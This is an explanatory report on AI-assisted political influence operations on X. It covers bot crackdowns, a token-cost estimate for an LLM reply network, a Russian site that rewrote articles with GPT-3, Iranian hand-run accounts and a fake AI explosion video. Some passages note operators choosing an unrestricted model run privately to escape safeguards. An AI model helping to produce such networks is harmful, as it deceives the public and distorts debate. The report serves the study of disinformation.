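The platform has evidence that is much harder for a careful operator to hide. Renée DiResta, who analyzed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, lists IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. She explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that these may show that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Outside researchers can follow an operation across several platforms and sometimes find that the company's attribution was wrong.

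X acted more aggressively against bots in 2026. In February, according to PiunikaWeb, Bier warned that the company could suspend accounts operated without a human "tapping on the screen", along with any associated accounts. X also restricted automated replies through its API, which other companies' software uses to post to the site. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) reports that in April Bier said X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute, or about 300,000 a day if that rate lasted.

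In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that, according to Bier, one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, or once every four or five days. X was taking 12 to 18 hours to respond to new methods. One wrongly flagged user got their account back about 12 hours after requesting a review.

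These measures should also hinder political reply bots, because they target automation regardless of the message. They would be less effective against a person posting AI-written text by hand from a hijacked account. Bier said that most of the 42,000 accounts were trying to attract paid promotions from AI companies and that 99.99% of spam on X was economically motivated. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* covered X's August announcement of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted against AI data centers. The 99.99% figure is hard to reconcile with that announcement, because if all 200,000 accounts were political and made up the other 0.01%, there would have to be two billion spam accounts.

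Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without data. ASPI criticized X executives for claiming interference by millions of accounts without publishing a method or a dataset. Twitter used to share such data. On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave researchers the posts of six networks it had traced to China and Iran. After the August 2026 announcement, DiResta was still asking what the other 199,800 accounts had done.

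## How cheap are these networks, and does anyone see them?

An operator with a language model may need very little money to run even a farm of 200,000 accounts. Linvill and Warren wrote that the 686-account American network was "likely relatively inexpensive to operate", at least compared with troll farms, the offices of paid staff who ran fake accounts during the 2016 and 2020 elections. They gave no budget, and only the operator knows the real one, but the cost of the writing is easy to estimate.

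### The price of 130,000 replies

Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose the model read 500 tokens for each reply (the system prompt, the operator's instructions and the tweet to answer) and wrote 60, or about 45 words. For 130,000 replies, it would read 65 million tokens and write 7.8 million. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the replies would cost $65 + $39 = $104, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

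The token counts and prices are assumptions, but even large errors in them would leave the cost low. An operator who generated three drafts of every reply and paid ten times as much per token would have spent about $3,100. After June 2024 the operator may have paid no fee per token, because Dolphin can run on a private machine. At 50 tokens a second, one computer would need about 43 hours to write everything the network posted in eight months. A person spending two minutes on each reply would need more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work.

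This estimate covers only the text. The operator also needed 686 accounts, which even at a dollar each would have cost more than six times as much as the writing. A few had the blue check marks that X sells by subscription. An operator who wants accounts to look unconnected usually rents proxies, which route each account's traffic through a different address. Someone also had to choose the matching pictures and banners. Writing or adapting the software that found suitable tweets and published the replies could easily have been the largest expense.

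The cost of replacing suspended accounts depends on how quickly X suspends them. Linvill and Warren searched archived data for network accounts that X had already removed and found none, so this operator may have spent almost nothing on replacements. The operator of a similar network would probably have spent more in 2026, when X was suspending automated accounts much faster.

CyberCX thought it possible that Green Cicada's system ran on "high-end consumer-grade hardware" and had a single developer. This estimate fits the arithmetic above, though CyberCX never saw the machines, and the workload would have been light because most of the network's 5,000 accounts were dormant.

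It is hard to compare the cost of these networks with that of the troll farms. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency at 400 people, who published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their height. That is two or three pieces per person per week, which cannot be the agency's whole output, because at that rate the 3 million Russian troll tweets that Linvill and Warren uncovered would have taken 58 years. The figures therefore give the size of the staff but can't be used to work out what each post cost.

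Campaigns that generate text with language models can still need a large staff. OpenAI found status reports describing Chinese campaigns that employed hundreds of people as well as language models. But models can reduce some of the work besides writing. According to OpenAI, one Chinese team asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

### What a propaganda site gained from AI

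The best evidence of how AI changes a propagandist's output comes from a website, DC Weekly. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025) compared articles the site published before and after its operators adopted a language model.

DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It published false stories, including one that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, among thousands of articles taken from other sites. Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied these articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the copying stopped abruptly and an article published that day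 included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The operators had published much less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. For each article, they estimated the share pᵢ belonging to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero for a single-topic article and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which they call almost double. This measures how mixed each article was rather than how many subjects the site covered, since a site with single-topic articles on all 28 topics would score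 zero. A second test is easier to interpret. An automatic classifier's average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after they controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

To test persuasion, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

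Cheaper writing is unlikely to explain the rise in output, because copying an article already cost almost nothing. A more likely explanation is that AI helped the operators select articles. Leaked notes show that they had the model score articles for importance, and rewriting let them use mainstream sources whose original tone did not suit them. The operators may also have decided to expand. Wack and colleagues had no information about costs, and they acknowledge that other things could have changed at the same time.

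An operator can publish much more AI-written text without making it noticeably less convincing, and this is the result that is useful for understanding networks on X. The persuasion scores don't apply to X, because the participants read whole articles, while a reader on X may spend a second or two on a fake reply.

### Accounts that people run by hand

Some of the most successful fake accounts Linvill has studied did not depend on language models. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, Linvill and Warren (2024) described over 80 accounts that posed mostly as British women and supported Scottish independence. They attributed the accounts to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that also runs influence operations, or to someone acting for it. The only use of AI they mention is in a handful of profile pictures.

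In *From Texas to Tehran* (March 2026), Murray and Linvill reported at least 62 more accounts linked to the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post lists 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky, which adds up to 61. Some posed as Latina women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, and others as people in Scotland, England and Ireland. The researchers saw no sign that a language model had written the posts, and some contained human mistakes. One account put a Persian character at the start of a hashtag (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*, 2026).

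Linvill told PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2026) that Iranian campaigns create accounts "by hand", integrate them into particular communities and later use the influence they have gained. The 2026 accounts followed that pattern. They posted about immigration raids or Scottish independence until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and within a day they began posting Iranian war propaganda.

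| Network on X | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account | Likes and reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reply bots, 2024 | 686 | 130,000 | 190 | 0.04 per post |
| Rwandan network, 2024 | 464 | 650,000 | 1,400 | Single digits at most on posts OpenAI examined |
| Iranian accounts, 2021–24 | Over 80 | About 250,000 | About 3,100 | About 17 per post |
| Iranian accounts, 2026 | 47 | 59,403 | About 1,260 | Thousands of reposts in total |

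The table covers different periods, so the comparison is only rough. The average Iranian account posted far more than the average American bot, so automated accounts are not necessarily more active. The advantage of automation is that one person can run hundreds of accounts.

Posts from the earlier Iranian network received about 400 times as many likes and reposts on average as those from the American one. The Iranian accounts had nearly 250,000 followers in total, or about 3,000 each, compared with 24 for the average American bot. Most of the Iranian posts got little response, but a few went viral, and the most popular got 82,000 likes and over a million views. Linvill and Warren therefore argue that researchers should not judge an influence operation by its median post. In early 2024 the Iranian network produced at least 4% of posts on X about Scottish independence, four to five times the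 share of the Scottish National Party's official account.

Much of this engagement may have been of limited use to Iran, because followers attracted by one subject did not automatically respond to another. The network's posts about Gaza generally received far fewer likes than its posts on British politics and Scottish independence, and in some weeks almost none.

The 2026 accounts were much less successful. According to the Clemson report, their reach was relatively limited, although they had potentially reached millions of users. Meta told Kornick (*Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, 2026) that a third of the listed Instagram accounts had been inactive during the war and the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers combined. Real Scottish and Irish people did interact with the fake profiles, according to Murray, but careful work by hand does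 not guarantee a large audience.

### PRISONBREAK

An operator can also use AI to make a few elaborate pieces of content instead of thousands of short texts. Linvill's team found 37 suspicious accounts and referred them to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats to civil society. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes the network of 53 profiles that it identified from this referral and named PRISONBREAK. The profiles posed as Iranians and called for the overthrow of Iran's government.

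On June 23, 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. By 12:36 the network's accounts were telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and urging them to go and free the prisoners.

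Most of those appeals received virtually no engagement. One, with a professionally edited video, got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Other videos, supposedly of Iranians shouting slogans from their balconies, had 20,000 to 60,000 views each. The operators posted in X discussion groups with thousands of members, and accounts that appeared to sell engagement reposted their material, which may explain some of the views. Citizen Lab also thought the operators might have paid X to promote some posts.

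The timing led Citizen Lab to conclude that an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran the network, though it could not confirm this. The call to storm the prison failed, but it was dangerous because anyone who acted on it would have walked toward a building that Israel had just bombed. Counts on X can understate the network's reach because they don't include people who saw the video of the fake explosion on news sites.

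### The data-center bot farm

On August 27, 2026, X described a network of 200,000 accounts but gave almost no evidence that it had an audience. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the company said 200 of the accounts were posting in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Those 200 accounts blamed data centers for straining the electricity grid and raising bills.

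The claim was politically useful to the AI industry. In June, a U.S. House committee had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American data centers. Linvill was already skeptical then. He told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), "We haven't found much," and said that Chinese bots weren't posting much about data centers and that China cared more about what people thought of China.

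TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes how Linvill looked for the posts after X's announcement. Clemson has a platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts, and he searched it for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and he identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Many posts linked to real news about an auction in which the grid operator PJM buys generating capacity for future years. Others carried AI-generated cartoons of data-center owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

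Linvill thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers. He called the episode a "non-story" and said that "no real humans saw these posts".

In June OpenAI had already described a campaign that used the same hashtag, which it called "Data Center Bandwagon", and Linvill said some of the posts X displayed had appeared in that report. The wording was similar too, since OpenAI had written of an attempt to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI". OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI found no evidence that their posts had spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts.

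Linvill searched for only one hashtag and found 59 of the 200 accounts. The operators also used other hashtags, such as #datacenters. TNW reports that each account posted two or three times, but the 90 posts he found average only 1.5 per account, so his search probably missed some. The other accounts may have been active for longer or found some readers. Posts with no likes may also have had a few views, so Linvill's remark that nobody saw the posts goes further than his evidence. X could settle this by publishing the view counts.

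Whatever the missing accounts did, Americans had other reasons to dislike data centers. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of respondents opposed new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. Texas governor Greg Abbott restricted construction and said he did so after listening to constituents. X's announcement about the Chinese posts received 3.2 million views, so it probably reached far more people than the posts did. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen of Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them.

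### Could a fake reply change anyone's mind?

Linvill doubted that AI-written posts alone would sway many voters in 2024. He and Warren wrote that no single account in the American network seemed to have a substantial impact, but that the views "add up". At about 36 views per post, the total would be 4.7 million, including views of the posts about sports. Linvill and Warren warned that people could use the same approach in "far more harmful ways", since the network used a model chosen for its lack of restrictions and could respond to whatever a person wrote.

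Neither views nor likes measure persuasion. Somebody who reposts a message saying "Retweet if you agree" probably agreed already, while a reader who slowly changes their mind may never click on anything. Posts without likes could also plausibly have an effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses the "illusory truth effect", in which people become more likely to believe a claim they encounter repeatedly. An operator could use a model to repeat one claim in hundreds of wordings. The American bots were not well suited to this, because they took their subjects from other people's tweets.

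Wack and colleagues point out that an operator who only wants to flood a conversation doesn't need readers to find the posts credible. The American operator apparently wanted to create a show of support, which is harder because it works only if readers believe the accounts belong to real people.

The American bots never answered anyone who replied to them, though arguing back might have made them seem more real. Programming them to answer would have taken some extra work, and each answer would have cost perhaps a tenth of a cent at the prices assumed above. Keeping a stranger on X in the conversation would be harder.
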